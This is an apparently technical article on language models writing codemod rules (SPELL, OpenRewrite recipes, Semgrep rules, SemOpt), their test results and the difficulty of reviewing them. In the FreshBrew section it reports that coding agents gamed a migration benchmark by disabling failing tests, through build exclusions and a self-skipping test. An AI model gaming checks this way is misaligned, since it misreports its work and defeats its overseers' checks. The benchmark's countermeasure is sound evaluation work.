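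In 15 of the 24 combinations, GPT-5.4's rules had a median of one match, presumably the code that the rule came from. A minority matched much more often, including 64 ast-grep rules for the one-statement Java fixes that each matched more than 20 times. Medians were higher on PyMigBench, between 2 and 12, probably because projects that move from the same old library to the same new one need many of the same changes.

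These counts need some caution because a match isn't necessarily a correct change. Llama produced 793 Comby rules that matched repeatedly, the most of any model, but the researchers found that many were too general. The GritQL counts on JMigBench can't measure generality, because the median is 91 matches for all three models in a dataset of only 45 changes, and Llama's rules contained practically no metavariables.

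GPT-5.4 wrote longer rules than GPT-oss-120B in all 24 combinations, and metavariables made up a smaller share of its patterns in 19 of them. On Defects4J with Comby and fixed samples, GPT-5.4's rules averaged 160 characters with 3% metavariables, compared with 68 characters and 16% for GPT-oss-120B.

GPT-5.4, the stronger of these two models, relied less on metavariables, partly because it attempted larger changes, which need more literal code in the pattern. GPT-oss-120B often covered only a fragment of the change. The design of the study probably contributed too. Copying the example closely is the safest way to reproduce it, since a more general rule can also change a similar line in the same file that the programmer left alone. And because the models couldn't use most conditions, the main way to narrow a rule was to include more literal code around the part that changes.

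The share of metavariables is also a poor guide to how general a rule is. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a single metavariable, `$$$BODY`, to stand for the entire body of a function. That barely changes the share but lets the rule match functions with different contents. GPT-oss-120B often added the metavariable `:[indent]` to its Comby rules to capture the spaces at the start of a line. This raises the share but makes the rule longer and, if anything, less general.

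GPT-5.4's rules are easy for a reviewer to follow because they look like ordinary code and their metavariables usually have meaningful names. But a rule that matches in only one place doesn't save any reading, because it contains the old and new code, just as the diff does, plus some extra notation. A short rule full of metavariables is quick to read but hard to approve, because the reviewer has to imagine everything it might match.

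Ramos and colleagues generalized 15 rules by dropping context and arguments unrelated to the change, which raised the number of matches in public code from 162 to 1,469. But the same procedure also produced a rule that turns `read_table(:[args])` into `read_csv(:[args])`. Both are pandas functions that load a file. `read_table` assumes that tabs separate the columns and `read_csv` assumes commas, so the rewritten code misreads some files unless the rule also adds a setting for tabs. The problem couldn't be seen in the example the rule came from, because that example didn't need the setting.

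### What one diff leaves open

The scaling rule has the same difficulty. The programmer's diff changes a line that assigns a value to `scaled_x_test`. If the rule keeps that name, it will miss a file where the variable is called `X_test_scaled`. Replacing the name with a metavariable lets the rule match that file, but the rule will then also change the line that scales the training data, where `fit_transform` is correct. The programmer probably wants something in between, such as matching any variable with "test" in its name. An ast-grep metavariable can't stand for part of a name, so the rule would need an extra constraint on the spelling, and the study allowed only basic matching.

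Researchers working on inferring programs from examples encountered this ambiguity long before language models could write rules. *Learning Syntactic Program Transformations from Examples* (2016) notes that as many as 10<sup>20</sup> different programs can be consistent with a set of examples, so a tool needs a way to rank them. A language model has an advantage because its training may have covered what `fit_transform` does and why test data is different. But it still has to guess how widely the programmer wants the change to apply.

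More examples would help, as they do in anti-unification. So would a brief explanation of the change, which Allain and colleagues suggest letting developers write in plain language. They also recommend having a person review and refine the rules before anyone applies them widely. They didn't test how much either suggestion would improve the results.

The models also didn't edit the code directly. Direct edits would have shown very little with this design, because the diff already contains the edited code and the model would only have to copy it. A fair comparison would need a second place in the code for each change, one the model hadn't seen, where both the rule and the direct edit could go wrong.

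## SPELL: migration scripts built from generated examples

Tools that infer rules from examples have little to work from when developers replace one library with another, because few projects have made any particular switch. SPELL, a research system that Ramos and colleagues described in February 2026, uses a language model to generate the examples. The model writes small programs and migrates them to the new library, and SPELL turns each migration into a script that people can read and an engine can run on other code.

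SPELL's approach developed from MELT, a rule miner that an overlapping team built in 2023 to update programs for new versions of a library. When a library's developers retire a function, they often update its internal code and tests in the same pull request, and MELT infers Comby rules from those edits. But when Ramos and colleagues checked 174 relevant pandas pull requests for the MELT study, only 41 contained a useful example. So they had GPT-4 write more examples, each with a function that used the old calls, an equivalent that used the new ones, and tests checking that the two gave the same results. SPELL gets all its examples from a model.

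### Inventing the examples

For each pair of libraries, SPELL goes through five steps:

1. The model proposes 100 use cases, which are small programs that either library could support, such as a tool that encrypts files.
2. It writes five implementations of each use case with the old library.
3. It writes five test files for each implementation.
4. It rewrites each implementation five times for the new library, keeping the same functions and arguments so that the same tests still apply.
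5. SPELL runs everything and keeps an example only if both versions pass the same tests and the tests run at least 60% of the lines in each.

In the fourth step, a model edits code directly, so it can make the same mistakes that models make in any direct edit. SPELL relies on the tests to remove these mistakes, and any that the tests miss can end up in the script.

Ramos and colleagues tried this on ten pairs of Python libraries with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and spent less than $100 on all their experiments. The model produced a working implementation for 650 of the 1,000 use cases and a migration that passed its tests for 449. Of the 870 examples that remained after the coverage filter, 269 were for the switch from Python's built-in `json` module to `orjson`, and none were for the switch from pandas to polars, another data analysis library. The pandas tests relied on pandas'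 own type of data table, so even a good polars version could fail them.

### Rule graphs

Switching libraries usually takes several connected edits, first to the import, then to the line that creates an object, then to the calls that use that object. SPELL writes its scripts for PolyglotPiranha, an engine from Uber that can link rules together. Ketkar, Ramos and colleagues (2024) introduced the engine in *A Lightweight Polyglot Code Transformation Language*.

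A PolyglotPiranha program is a graph whose nodes are rules. Each edge specifies which rule comes next and how far from the last edit the engine should look for matches. This scope can be the whole codebase, the same file, class or method, or just the code immediately around the edit.

One of their examples removes a function called `isLocEnabled` and treats its answer as `true` from then on. The first rule, called a seed, deletes the function's declaration in a Java file and stores its name. A global edge leads to a rule that deletes imports of that name throughout the codebase. In each file where the engine deletes an import, the next rule replaces calls to the function with `true`. That leaves clumsy code behind, which further rules tidy up. Here is what happens to a function in Kotlin, another language in the same codebase:

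```kotlin
// original
if (isLocEnabled() || x > 0) { return x + 1 }
return 2

// replace the call
if (true || x > 0) { return x + 1 }
return 2

// simplify the condition
if (true) { return x + 1 }
return 2

// remove the condition
return x + 1
return 2

// remove code that can never run
return x + 1
```

Each edit creates the match for the next rule, and the engine continues until nothing matches. The tidying rules apply only to code around the previous edit, so they don't simplify unrelated code.

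The edges matter as much as the rules to a reviewer because they set where each rule applies. The rule that replaces calls has the pattern `:[name]()`, where `:[name]` already holds the value `isLocEnabled`. With a global scope, it would also change calls to any unrelated function of the same name, but a file scope limits it to files that imported the intended function. The reviewer also has to track what each metavariable holds, because a new match overwrites the old value. The engine does some of this checking by confirming, before it runs, that every path through the graph supplies the values the rules need.

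### From an example to a script

SPELL first uses anti-unification, adapted from MELT, to propose a rule for each passage that differs between the old and new versions of a program. Some of these rules are too broad or wrong, and the rules are not linked to one another.

An agent running on GPT-4.1 then has up to 10 rounds to build them into a working graph. In each round, it can try a single rule, add rules to the graph, revise the graph or run the tests. It receives the resulting code or error message, along with hints from SPELL about common causes of failure. The loop ends early if the migrated program passes its tests. The researchers assumed that the model lacked knowledge of PolyglotPiranha, so its instructions include a long explanation of the language with worked examples.

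### Results on generated programs

A script counted as successful if it removed every call to the old library and the resulting program passed its tests. Ramos and colleagues also ran MELT on the same examples.

| Old and new library | Examples | SPELL: successful (%) | MELT: successful (%) | Sibling programs migrated by SPELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `json` to `orjson` | 269 | 96.7 | 57.6 | 258 of 291 |
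| `logging` to `loguru` | 114 | 85.1 | 72.8 | 64 of 93 |
| `time` to `pendulum` | 60 | 78.3 | 11.7 | 35 of 73 |
| `requests` to `httpx` | 65 | 76.9 | 12.3 | 39 of 63 |
| `lxml` to BeautifulSoup | 32 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 0 of 21 |
| `pathlib` to `pyfilesystem2` | 21 | 52.4 | 28.6 | 1 of 15 |
| `cryptography` to `pycryptodome` | 79 | 48.1 | 6.3 | 3 of 46 |
| `argparse` to `click` | 215 | 44.2 | 17.2 | 91 of 170 |
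| `jinja2` to `mako` | 15 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0 of 3 |

On average, SPELL succeeded 61.6% of the time and MELT 22.9%. SPELL did best where one call simply replaces another, as with `json`. It did worst with `jinja2`, a library for web page templates, largely because the templates are inside strings, which PolyglotPiranha can't rewrite.

Ramos and colleagues attribute much of SPELL's lead to how it links rules together. They may be right, but SPELL's agent also had 10 rounds of feedback from the tests while MELT had none, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of linking rules.

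The success rates also measure each script on the program it came from, using tests the agent could run while revising it. The last column is more informative because it covers sibling programs, which are other implementations of the same use case that the agent hadn't worked on. SPELL's scripts migrated 491 of them, or about 63%. More than half of these were `json` programs, and without them the share falls to 48%. A sibling counted as migrated if at least one script worked on it, so a developer would still have to find the right script.

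### Code that looks different from the example

A SPELL script handles only the patterns that appear in its example. PyCraft, the 2024 tool that generates variations of a change, was an earlier attempt to deal with this problem. Its developers describe a change that replaces a loop for adding up numbers with a call to `numpy.sum`. A rule inferred from the first loop below misses the second, though both do the same thing:

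```python
for elem in elements:
    result = elem + result

for i in range(len(losses)):
    loss += losses[i]
```

PyCraft prompted a model for other ways to write the original loop. Many of the answers were wrong, and others were correct but odd, such as a loop that sorted the numbers before adding them. Tests and other checks removed most of these, leaving an average of 58 variants for each kind of change. Rules inferred from these variants matched 14 times as many sites as an older tool found, according to *Unprecedented Code Change Automation*. Project maintainers accepted 72 of the 86 changes that PyCraft's developers submitted.

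Ramos and colleagues suggest combining this technique with SPELL. The combination would probably find more sites, but each structurally different variant may need its own rule, which could leave a reviewer with dozens of rules to read.

### Eighteen real projects

Ramos and colleagues also ran SPELL's scripts on 18 open-source projects and counted how many of each project's tests passed before and after. They read each project's code and chose the script that suited it best, so the results show what the scripts can do when a knowledgeable person selects them.

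Ten projects kept all their tests passing, five lost some, and three lost most or all of them. In pywbem, 16 rewrites reduced the number of passing tests from 2,499 to 0. In qutip, 29 rewrites reduced it from 1,585 to 147, and in the small project harambot it fell from 8 to 0. The researchers found that the scripts behind the failures had typically done part of the migration correctly but left the rest undone.

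Nobody would merge a change that breaks 2,499 tests, so failures like these waste time but do little damage. The successes are harder to judge, partly because two of the ten projects started with only one or two passing tests. The researchers also left the old libraries installed, because the scripts usually didn't replace every use of them, so any call that a script missed could still work. This might explain why SPELL's scripts for `lxml`, a library for reading web pages and similar files, kept every test passing in all three real projects despite migrating none of the 21 sibling programs.

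### Fernet to AES

The paper's main example shows how a script can pass its tests and still remove something important. It starts with a function that encrypts a document using Fernet, an encryption format supported by the `cryptography` library, and moves it to the AES cipher in `pycryptodome`. In simplified notation, the script looks roughly like this:

```
replace_import  (seed)
  match:    from cryptography.fernet import Fernet
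  replace:  from Crypto.Cipher import AES
            from Crypto.Util.Padding import pad
  next:     replace_decl, same file

replace_decl
  match:    :[var] = Fernet(:[key])
  replace:  :[var] = AES.new(:[key], AES.MODE_CBC)
  next:     replace_encrypt, same function

replace_encrypt
  match:    :[out] = :[var].encrypt(:[data])
  replace:  :[out] = :[var].iv + :[var].encrypt(pad(:[data], AES.block_size))
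```

AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so `pad` extends the message to a multiple of that length. In CBC mode, the cipher mixes each block with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it. The first block has no predecessor, so the cipher uses 16 random bytes called the initialization vector, or IV. Decryption needs the same IV, so the last rule puts it in front of the encrypted message. The migrated function in the paper uses the variable `iv` without defining it, but any test that ran the function would expose that.

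Tests are less likely to expose the loss of authentication. Fernet encrypts each message with AES in CBC mode and also signs it. The migrated code still uses AES in CBC mode, so it can look equivalent, but it drops the signature. The Fernet specification requires the program to check the signature before decrypting, and cryptography's *Fernet (symmetric encryption)* guarantees that nobody can alter a message without the key. CBC mode alone provides "confidentiality but not data integrity", according to PyCryptodome's *Classic modes of operation for symmetric block ciphers*.

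Suppose the document reads "pay 100". The last step in decrypting the first block combines it with the IV bit by bit, so flipping a bit in the IV flips the same bit in the message. Because the characters 1 and 9 differ by a single bit, an attacker who flips that bit in the fifth byte of the stored data turns "pay 100" into "pay 900" without knowing the key. The new code decrypts the altered data without an error, whereas Fernet raises an `InvalidToken` error for the same kind of tampering.

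SPELL's approach to testing makes this easy to miss. Ramos and colleagues say that tests for a file encryption program should check that decryption restores the original file, and should not inspect the encrypted data. That is sensible, since the two libraries produce different encrypted data, but it leads to tests like this:

```python
assert decrypt(encrypt("pay 100", key), key) == "pay 100"
```

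Given a suitable key, correct code in either library passes. The test can also run every line of both functions, so a coverage threshold doesn't help. A test that tampers with the data would reveal the difference:

```python
data = bytearray(encrypt("pay 100", key))
data[4] ^= 8          # flip one bit
with pytest.raises(Exception):
    decrypt(bytes(data), key)
```

This passes with Fernet and fails with the migrated code.

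A reviewer could also find the problem by reading the script's second rule, which replaces `Fernet` with `AES.MODE_CBC`. If they knew both libraries, they would probably ask for an authenticated mode such as GCM, which PyCryptodome's *Modern modes of operation for symmetric block ciphers* describes. Otherwise they would see only one kind of encryption replacing another, because the rule contains no reference to signatures.

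The same line also changes how the program handles keys. A Fernet key is 44 characters of text that encode 32 bytes. PyCryptodome accepts AES keys of 16, 24 or 32 bytes, so an existing Fernet key causes an error. A developer could remove the error by decoding the key first, but AES would then use all 32 bytes for encryption, whereas Fernet uses the first 16 for signing and the last 16 for encryption. The program could no longer read documents it had encrypted before the migration. A round-trip test wouldn't show this either, because it encrypts a new document each time.

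Decryption complicates the script further. Fernet creates its cipher object the same way for encryption and decryption, but `pycryptodome` needs the IV from the stored message when it creates one for decryption. The rule for `Fernet(key)` would therefore have to produce different code in different functions. Complications like this may be one reason SPELL's scripts worked on only 3 of the 46 sibling programs for this pair of libraries.

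### How far to trust model-written tests

MELT had already shown that examples that pass their tests can still produce bad rules. It inferred 156 rules from model-written examples that had passed, and a manual check found that 42 of the rules were wrong. One converted a value passed to the pandas function `shift` into a timestamp, which is correct for columns of dates but wrong for other data. Another rule, which lacked type information, caused 81 new test failures in four real projects because it also changed calls unrelated to pandas.

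Coverage is a poor safeguard against such errors because it measures which lines a test runs, not whether the test checks the result. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that model-written tests triggered between 25% and 78% of the faults in model-written code but detected at most 10%. The tests often reached the faulty code without checking for the right behavior.

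The order in which code and tests are written also affects how many faults the tests catch. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write tests for faulty programs. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when the models wrote them after the faulty code, and 25% when they wrote them beforehand. SPELL's model also sees the original program before it writes the tests, so it may build that program's bugs into them. This is less of a problem for migration, which aims to preserve what the original program does. The tests are also written before the migrated version, so they can't copy its mistakes. Their main weakness is that they compare the two versions only in the situations they include.

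Models newer than SPELL's still write unreliable tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports on test suites that four models wrote from a specification alone. Suites by Claude Fable 5 accepted a correct human-written program 56% of the time, the highest rate of the four, but rejected only 13% of the wrong programs. Suites by GLM-5.2 accepted the correct program 42% of the time and rejected 84% of the wrong ones. The figures for wrong programs come from few repositories and are quite uncertain.

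However, a single well-chosen test can make a large difference. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied repairs to programs after 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database SQLite. Checks with typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, based on the release notes, reduced this to 6.5%. For the Fernet migration, the equivalent would be a tampered message, an idea a tester could get from the first sentence of Fernet's documentation.

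In that part of the study, the repairs were combinations of prewritten code fragments. Chen and colleagues also had models write whole programs, and looked at the wrong ones that ran without errors on typical inputs. For gpt-oss-20b, the extra input reduced the share of these programs that passed from 52% to 11%. GPT-5.6-luna produced few wrong programs, but 48% of them still passed.

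## OpenRewrite recipes and Semgrep rules: what the reviewer has to read

SPELL is a research system, but many software teams already use OpenRewrite and Semgrep. OpenRewrite mainly upgrades and tidies Java projects, and its users call its codemods recipes. Semgrep is mainly a security scanner, though its rules can also include a fix. A language model can write both recipes and rules, but the reviewer may have to read anything from a short pattern to a full Java program.

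### The same Java change in both tools

The Java library Apache Commons Lang has a method, `StringUtils.equals(a, b)`, that compares two pieces of text and handles nulls. Java's own `Objects.equals(a, b)` does the same for ordinary strings, so a team that wants to drop the library might replace `StringUtils.equals` with it.

`StringUtils.equals` and `Objects.equals` aren't fully interchangeable. `StringUtils.equals` compares characters and accepts other kinds of text besides strings, such as a `StringBuilder`, an object for assembling text piece by piece. `Objects.equals` uses the first object's definition of equality, and a `StringBuilder` is equal only to itself. If `a` is a `StringBuilder` containing "admin" and `b` is the string "admin", `StringUtils.equals(a, b)` returns true and `Objects.equals(a, b)` returns false. The code still compiles after the replacement, so the codemod has to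 check the argument types.

OpenRewrite's *Types of recipes* suggests a Refaster template for this replacement. In this format, the developer writes the old and new code as two small Java methods. Without its description and some routine imports, the template looks like this:

```java
import java.util.Objects;
import org.apache.commons.lang3.StringUtils;

class UseObjectsEquals {
    @BeforeTemplate
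    boolean before(String a, String b) {
        return StringUtils.equals(a, b);
    }

    @AfterTemplate
    boolean after(String a, String b) {
        return Objects.equals(a, b);
    }
}
```

The parameters `a` and `b` act as metavariables, and their types limit what they match. Both are declared as `String`, so the recipe does not change calls with a `StringBuilder`.

OpenRewrite can check this because it works on a Lossless Semantic Tree. OpenRewrite's *Lossless Semantic Trees (LST)* explains that this tree records the type of each piece of code, even if the definition is in another file or project. The tree also stores the spacing, so OpenRewrite can print it back as text without disturbing the layout. A normal run overwrites the changed files. OpenRewrite's plugins for the build tools Maven and Gradle have a separate dry-run command that writes the diffs to a patch file instead.

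Recipes usually come with tests, each of which gives some code before and after the change. If a test has no "after" version, it passes only if the recipe changes nothing, as OpenRewrite's *Writing a Java refactoring recipe* describes. For this recipe, the most useful test is probably one of that kind:

```java
@Test
void leavesStringBuilderAlone() {
    rewriteRun(
      java(
        """
          import org.apache.commons.lang3.StringUtils;

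          class Login {
              boolean same(StringBuilder a, String b) {
                  return StringUtils.equals(a, b);
              }
          }
          """
      )
    );
}
```

A reviewer who had never thought about `StringBuilder` would learn about the problem from this test.

The Semgrep version is a YAML file:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: use-objects-equals
    languages: [java]
    severity: LOW
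    message: Use Objects.equals to compare strings.
    patterns:
      - pattern: org.apache.commons.lang3.StringUtils.equals($A, $B)
      - metavariable-type:
          metavariable: $A
          type: String
      - metavariable-type:
          metavariable: $B
          type: String
    fix: java.util.Objects.equals($A, $B)
```

The pattern uses the class's full name but also matches the short form `StringUtils.equals` in files that import the class. The replacement uses a full name because a Semgrep fix is a simple search and replace, so it can't add the import that the short name `Objects` would need. OpenRewrite can add imports, and the expected output of a test in OpenRewrite's *Recipe development* includes a new import line.

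The two `metavariable-type` conditions, documented in Semgrep's *Match captured metavariables with specific types*, are meant to exclude `StringBuilder`. However, Semgrep infers types one file at a time. According to its documentation, this is only guaranteed to work for local variables and arguments, and it doesn't work for class fields. The table shows the effect on four kinds of call.

| Call | OpenRewrite template | Semgrep without type conditions | Semgrep with type conditions |
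|---|---|---|---|
| `StringUtils.equals(a, b)` with two local strings | changed | changed | changed |
| `StringUtils.equals(user.getName(), b)`, with `getName` defined in another file | changed | changed | probably missed |
| `StringUtils.equals(builder, b)` with a `StringBuilder` | left alone | changed, wrongly | left alone |
| `StringUtils::equals`, which passes the method itself to other code | missed | missed | missed |

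With Semgrep, the team has to choose between missing some calls and breaking others. Missing some is better here, because the compiler will report any leftover calls once the team removes the library, while nothing will report a comparison that has started to return false.

For the Semgrep rule, a reviewer has to check that:

- the pattern names the right class, since version 2 of the library used the package `org.apache.commons.lang`, without the 3
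- both arguments have a type condition
- the replacement compiles in every file without a new import
- the team has some way to find the calls that the rule misses

The reviewer should check the class name in the template the same way, and look carefully at the parameter types, because changing `String` to `CharSequence` would let `StringBuilder` back in. The reviewer doesn't have to check imports, but should make sure that OpenRewrite had complete type information for every project, because a recipe that relies on types will usually skip code with unknown types and report no error.

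### Exclusions and fixes in Semgrep

Most of Semgrep's power comes from combining patterns. *Rule structure syntax* describes about a dozen operators for this. `pattern-either` accepts any of several patterns, `pattern-not` excludes code that matches, and `pattern-inside` requires the match to be inside a larger piece of code. Other conditions restrict what a metavariable can hold, such as a number below 1024 or a name that fits a regular expression.

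Semgrep's *Rule-defined fix* gives an example for `requests`, a Python library for fetching web pages. By default, its calls can wait forever for a reply, so the rule adds a limit of 30 seconds. Shortened and slightly rearranged, it looks like this:

```yaml
patterns:
  - pattern-either:
      - pattern: requests.get(...)
      - pattern: requests.post(...)
      # and five more methods
  - pattern-not: requests.$METHOD(..., timeout=$SECONDS, ...)
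  - pattern-not: requests.$METHOD(..., **$OPTIONS)
fix-regex:
  regex: '(.*)\)'
  replacement: '\1, timeout=30)'
```

The three dots stand for any number of arguments. The first exclusion skips calls that already set a timeout. The second skips calls that pass a bundle of named arguments, which might contain one. The original file lists the exclusions first, but the order makes no difference because Semgrep always finds the positive matches, then removes the excluded ones, then applies any conditions on metavariables. A reviewer has to read the rule in the same order.

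The patterns are fairly easy to check, and someone who knows the library might notice that the full list leaves out `requests.options`. The fix is harder. It takes the text of the call, captures everything up to the last parenthesis and inserts the timeout before it. This works for a call on one line. But Semgrep's documentation specifies that the replacement behaves like Python's `re.sub`, in which a dot doesn't match a line break and every match gets replaced. For a call on two lines, that would give:

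```python
# before
requests.get(build_url(host),
             headers=headers)

# after
requests.get(build_url(host, timeout=30),
             headers=headers, timeout=30)
```

The result is valid Python, but it also passes a timeout to `build_url`, which probably doesn't accept one. Few reviewers would predict this from the regular expression. A Semgrep dry run (`--autofix --dryrun`) would show the extra argument if the codebase contained such a call.

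Simpler fixes can go wrong too. Another example in the same documentation replaces `exit($X)` with `sys.exit($X)`. It doesn't add `import sys`, so in a file without that import, the program will fail when it tries to exit. The rule also misses a plain `exit()`, because `$X` has to match exactly one argument.

Semgrep rules can have tests as well. In a sample file, the author puts a `ruleid` comment above each line the rule should match and an `ok` comment above lines it should skip. A second file can hold the expected result of the fix. For the timeout rule, a reviewer might ask for a sample call that spans two lines, which would be quicker than working through the regular expression.

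### From a YAML list to a Java program

OpenRewrite recipes come in three forms. The Refaster template is the middle one. It can replace only one expression with another, or one statement with another. The simplest form is a YAML file that combines existing recipes and sets their options. OpenRewrite has one for moving to version 5 of Apache HttpClient, a library for web requests. With the recipe names shortened and some entries left out, part of it looks like this:

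```yaml
recipeList:
  - UpgradeApacheHttpClient_4_5
  - ChangeDependency:
      oldArtifactId: httpclient
      newArtifactId: httpclient5
      newVersion: 5.1.x
  - UpgradeApacheHttpClient_5_DeprecatedMethods
```

This list is easy to read but doesn't contain the actual changes. The last line names a recipe that makes a set of edits to deprecated methods, and a reviewer has to open that recipe, which may be another list, to find out what the edits are. Most reviewers will rely on the maintainers' tests and a dry run. That is reasonable for recipes that many projects have already used, but less so for one that a model recently wrote and included in the list.

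A YAML recipe can also produce different results over time. The version `5.1.x` means any release in the 5.1 series, so the result can depend on which releases exist when the recipe runs. The recipes it lists also change, since OpenRewrite publishes a new version every few weeks. A team that wants to run exactly what it reviewed needs to pin both versions.

YAML recipes can have preconditions, which OpenRewrite's *Declarative YAML format* describes as a way to apply a recipe to only some of the files. Preconditions are themselves recipes, so the reviewer has to know what each one looks for.

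The third form is a visitor, a Java program that moves through the tree and can change any part of it. Some changes need a visitor, such as adding `final` to variables that are never reassigned. That recipe has to follow each variable through the code, which a template can't do.

OpenRewrite's tutorial builds a small visitor that adds a method called `hello()` to a chosen class, unless the class already has one. Written as a loop, its check for an existing method amounts to this:

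```java
for (Statement s : classDecl.getBody().getStatements()) {
    if (s instanceof J.MethodDeclaration m
            && m.getSimpleName().equals("hello")) {
        return classDecl;   // already there, so change nothing
    }
}
```

The visitor searches the class body for a method named `hello`. If the class has a method `hello(String name)`, the visitor skips the class, even though Java treats that as a different method from `hello()`. If the class inherits `hello()` from a parent, the visitor doesn't find it and adds a new version that overrides the inherited one. The tutorial's three tests cover neither case. They check that the recipe adds the method, keeps an existing `hello()`, and leaves other classes alone.

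These gaps don't matter much in a tutorial meant only to teach the basics, but in a real recipe a reviewer would have to find them like any other bug, by reading the code and thinking of cases the author forgot. The reviewer would also need to know OpenRewrite's own classes, such as `J.MethodDeclaration`. Testing helps more than usual here because the test framework checks the types and structure of the changed tree as well as the printed text, according to *Module 4*, a lesson from Moderne, the company behind OpenRewrite. But OpenRewrite's *Java LST examples* warns that a recipe can still produce code that doesn't compile.

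A visitor is ordinary Java code, so it can also do things unrelated to the tree. Unless the team isolates it, it has the same permissions as the build that runs it, and it could read passwords from the environment or contact a server. Some recipes have good reasons to act outside the tree, and OpenRewrite has a guide to writing recipes that run other command-line tools. A Semgrep rule can't start a program, and any bad code it writes into the repository appears in the diff.

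More powerful recipe formats are therefore harder to review, and OpenRewrite advises authors to use YAML or a template whenever either is enough. It would be sensible to give a model the same instruction and to run any visitor it does write in a sandbox. A rule in the weaker language can still be hard to read, though. The timeout fix is hard to check because it edits the call as plain text with a regular expression. A basic fix such as `requests.get($...ARGS, timeout=30)`, where `$...ARGS` holds all the existing arguments, would be much easier to read.

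### Models that choose or write recipes

The safest use of a model may be to choose recipes that people have already written and tested. The reviewer then reads only the names and options of the chosen recipes. OpenRewrite listed 2,922 recipes in December 2024, and Moderne sells tools that let coding agents run them directly. There seems to be no published measurement of how often agents choose the right ones.

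However, existing recipes often don't complete a migration. *FreshBrew*, the 2025 comparison on 228 Java projects, required each project to compile on a newer version of Java and pass its original tests. OpenRewrite got 54.4% of the projects to compile on Java 17, but only 7.0% passed their tests. The best agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 79.8% to compile and 63.2% to pass. Even among the projects that OpenRewrite could parse, only 10.1% passed. The recipe couldn't handle, for example, dependencies that didn't work with the new version and had no simple replacement.

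Some of the agents' successes came from disabling tests. One agent edited the build settings to exclude two failing tests. Another, running on GPT-4.1, made a test skip itself on newer versions of Java. To catch this, the benchmark also rejected any project whose tests covered noticeably less code than before. That lowered the best agent's score from 63.2% to 52.3%, while OpenRewrite's stayed at 7.0%. A recipe could also disable tests, but a reviewer could find that instruction in the recipe before running it.

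The models in that comparison are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. Combining the two methods may also need less model use than an agent alone. *MigrationBench* (2025), another benchmark of Java upgrades, reports that adding static analysis (checking code without running it) gave results similar to agents working alone, with 11% less model use.

Models can also write new recipes. SkillsMP's *writing-openrewrite-recipes* has instructions for coding agents on writing all three forms, but it includes no success rates. The closest evidence is still Reyes and colleagues' test of Java transforms, in which success depended heavily on the model.

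More is known about Semgrep rules, although the studies mostly cover rules that find code rather than change it. The main weakness is that the rules fit their examples too closely. In one experiment in *SecReason* (2026), an agent running on GLM-5.3 wrote rules to detect security flaws in code generated by models. The rules found 99.7% of the flaws in the 888 programs the agent had used to develop them, with 98.2% precision, whereas Semgrep's official rules found 36.7%. When the agent developed rules from a random half of the tasks, they found 97.0% of the flaws in that half and only 7.0% in the other.

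Testing such rules only on the agent's own examples would have made the rules look nearly perfect. The remedy is to hide some examples from the agent, as Cummins and colleagues did in Meta's experiment.

Rule quality also varies a lot. *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (2025) tested 311 model-written Semgrep rules for spotting malicious software packages. About half (158) had a precision of nearly 97.1%. Nearly 40 had a precision close to zero, and 62 matched no malicious packages. A trial run on known examples would have removed many of the bad rules without anyone reading them.

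### Rules that find the sites for a model to edit

A rule doesn't have to make the change itself. In a mixed design, a rule finds the sites and a model then writes the edit at each one. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *SemOpt*, used this approach to make programs run faster. Their system works as follows:

1. A model reads thousands of past code changes that improved speed and summarizes each one in a sentence.
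2. A clustering program groups similar summaries into strategies, of which there were 155 for C and C++.
3. For each strategy, a model writes up to 50 Semgrep rules, five from each of up to 10 example changes.
4. Semgrep runs all the rules on the code to be improved and ranks the matches by how many rules agree on them.
5. For each of the top 25 matches in a function, a model receives the function, the line numbers and the strategy, and writes a new version of the function.

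The rules can be rough because the model makes the final decision and may leave the code unchanged. Rules written by a model only had to run without errors. The model had up to seven rounds to fix any errors, and 5,057 of 5,535 attempts succeeded.

One of these rules shows how little that requirement guarantees. It looks for code that checks whether a container holds anything by counting its contents, and recommends the faster `empty()` method:

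```yaml
patterns:
  - pattern: $CONTAINER.size() > 0
  - pattern-not: $CONTAINER.empty()
fix: $CONTAINER.empty()
```

The fix inverts the condition. `size() > 0` is true when the container holds something, and `empty()` is true when it doesn't, so the replacement should be `!$CONTAINER.empty()`. The second pattern is also useless, because code that matches the first can never match it. Neither mistake caused any harm, since SemOpt doesn't use the fix, and the version in the paper is correct. But if a developer had taken the rule from the library and run it with `--autofix`, it would have reversed every condition it matched. Reading the rule would have been enough to catch this error.

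Other mistakes depend on the site. One strategy swaps the two halves of a condition so that the cheaper check runs first. The rule for it matches an `if` whose first half negates a function call and whose second half compares a field with a number. That would include this line:

```c
if (!is_null(p) && p->count > 0)
```

Swapping the halves of the condition makes the program read `p->count` before checking that `p` exists, which can cause a crash. The rule doesn't distinguish this case from a harmless swap. The model that writes the edit might, but a reviewer who has approved only the rule can't know whether it did.

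Zhao and colleagues tested SemOpt with DeepSeek-V3 on 151 C and C++ tasks from real projects. It reproduced the developer's improvement, or an equivalent one, in 64. The same model solved nine when asked only to speed up the code, and 36 when also shown similar past changes. SemOpt had an advantage, because a task counted as solved if any of its 25 proposals was right. With only the top proposal, it solved 35. Removing the line numbers reduced the total from 64 to 51, and removing the strategy instead reduced it to 41.

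The rules matched far more code than the developers had changed. They found the right place and strategy in 82.8% of the tasks, but only 1.56% of all their matches had both right. Keeping only the top 25 matches raised that share to 5.13% but reduced the share of tasks covered to 58.9%. A match counted as wrong even if it led to a different improvement that worked, so these figures understate how many matches were useful. When the researchers checked the suggestions by hand, they judged 89.86% to be correct and faster.

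The remaining suggestions included 237 failures, and most were not obvious. In 157, the edit changed what the program did, mishandled an unusual input or introduced a possible bug. Only 31 had problems with compiling. On five large C and C++ projects, 72.43% of SemOpt's edits passed the projects' own tests.

Semgrep's limited rule language rarely kept SemOpt from finding the code to change. In 109 tasks, SemOpt's output didn't exactly match the developer's, and 22 of those failed because no rule found the code. Semgrep couldn't express the needed pattern in one of the 22, and the model had written its rules too narrowly in the other 21. A simple rule language may therefore be enough for finding code, even where it would be too weak to make the change.

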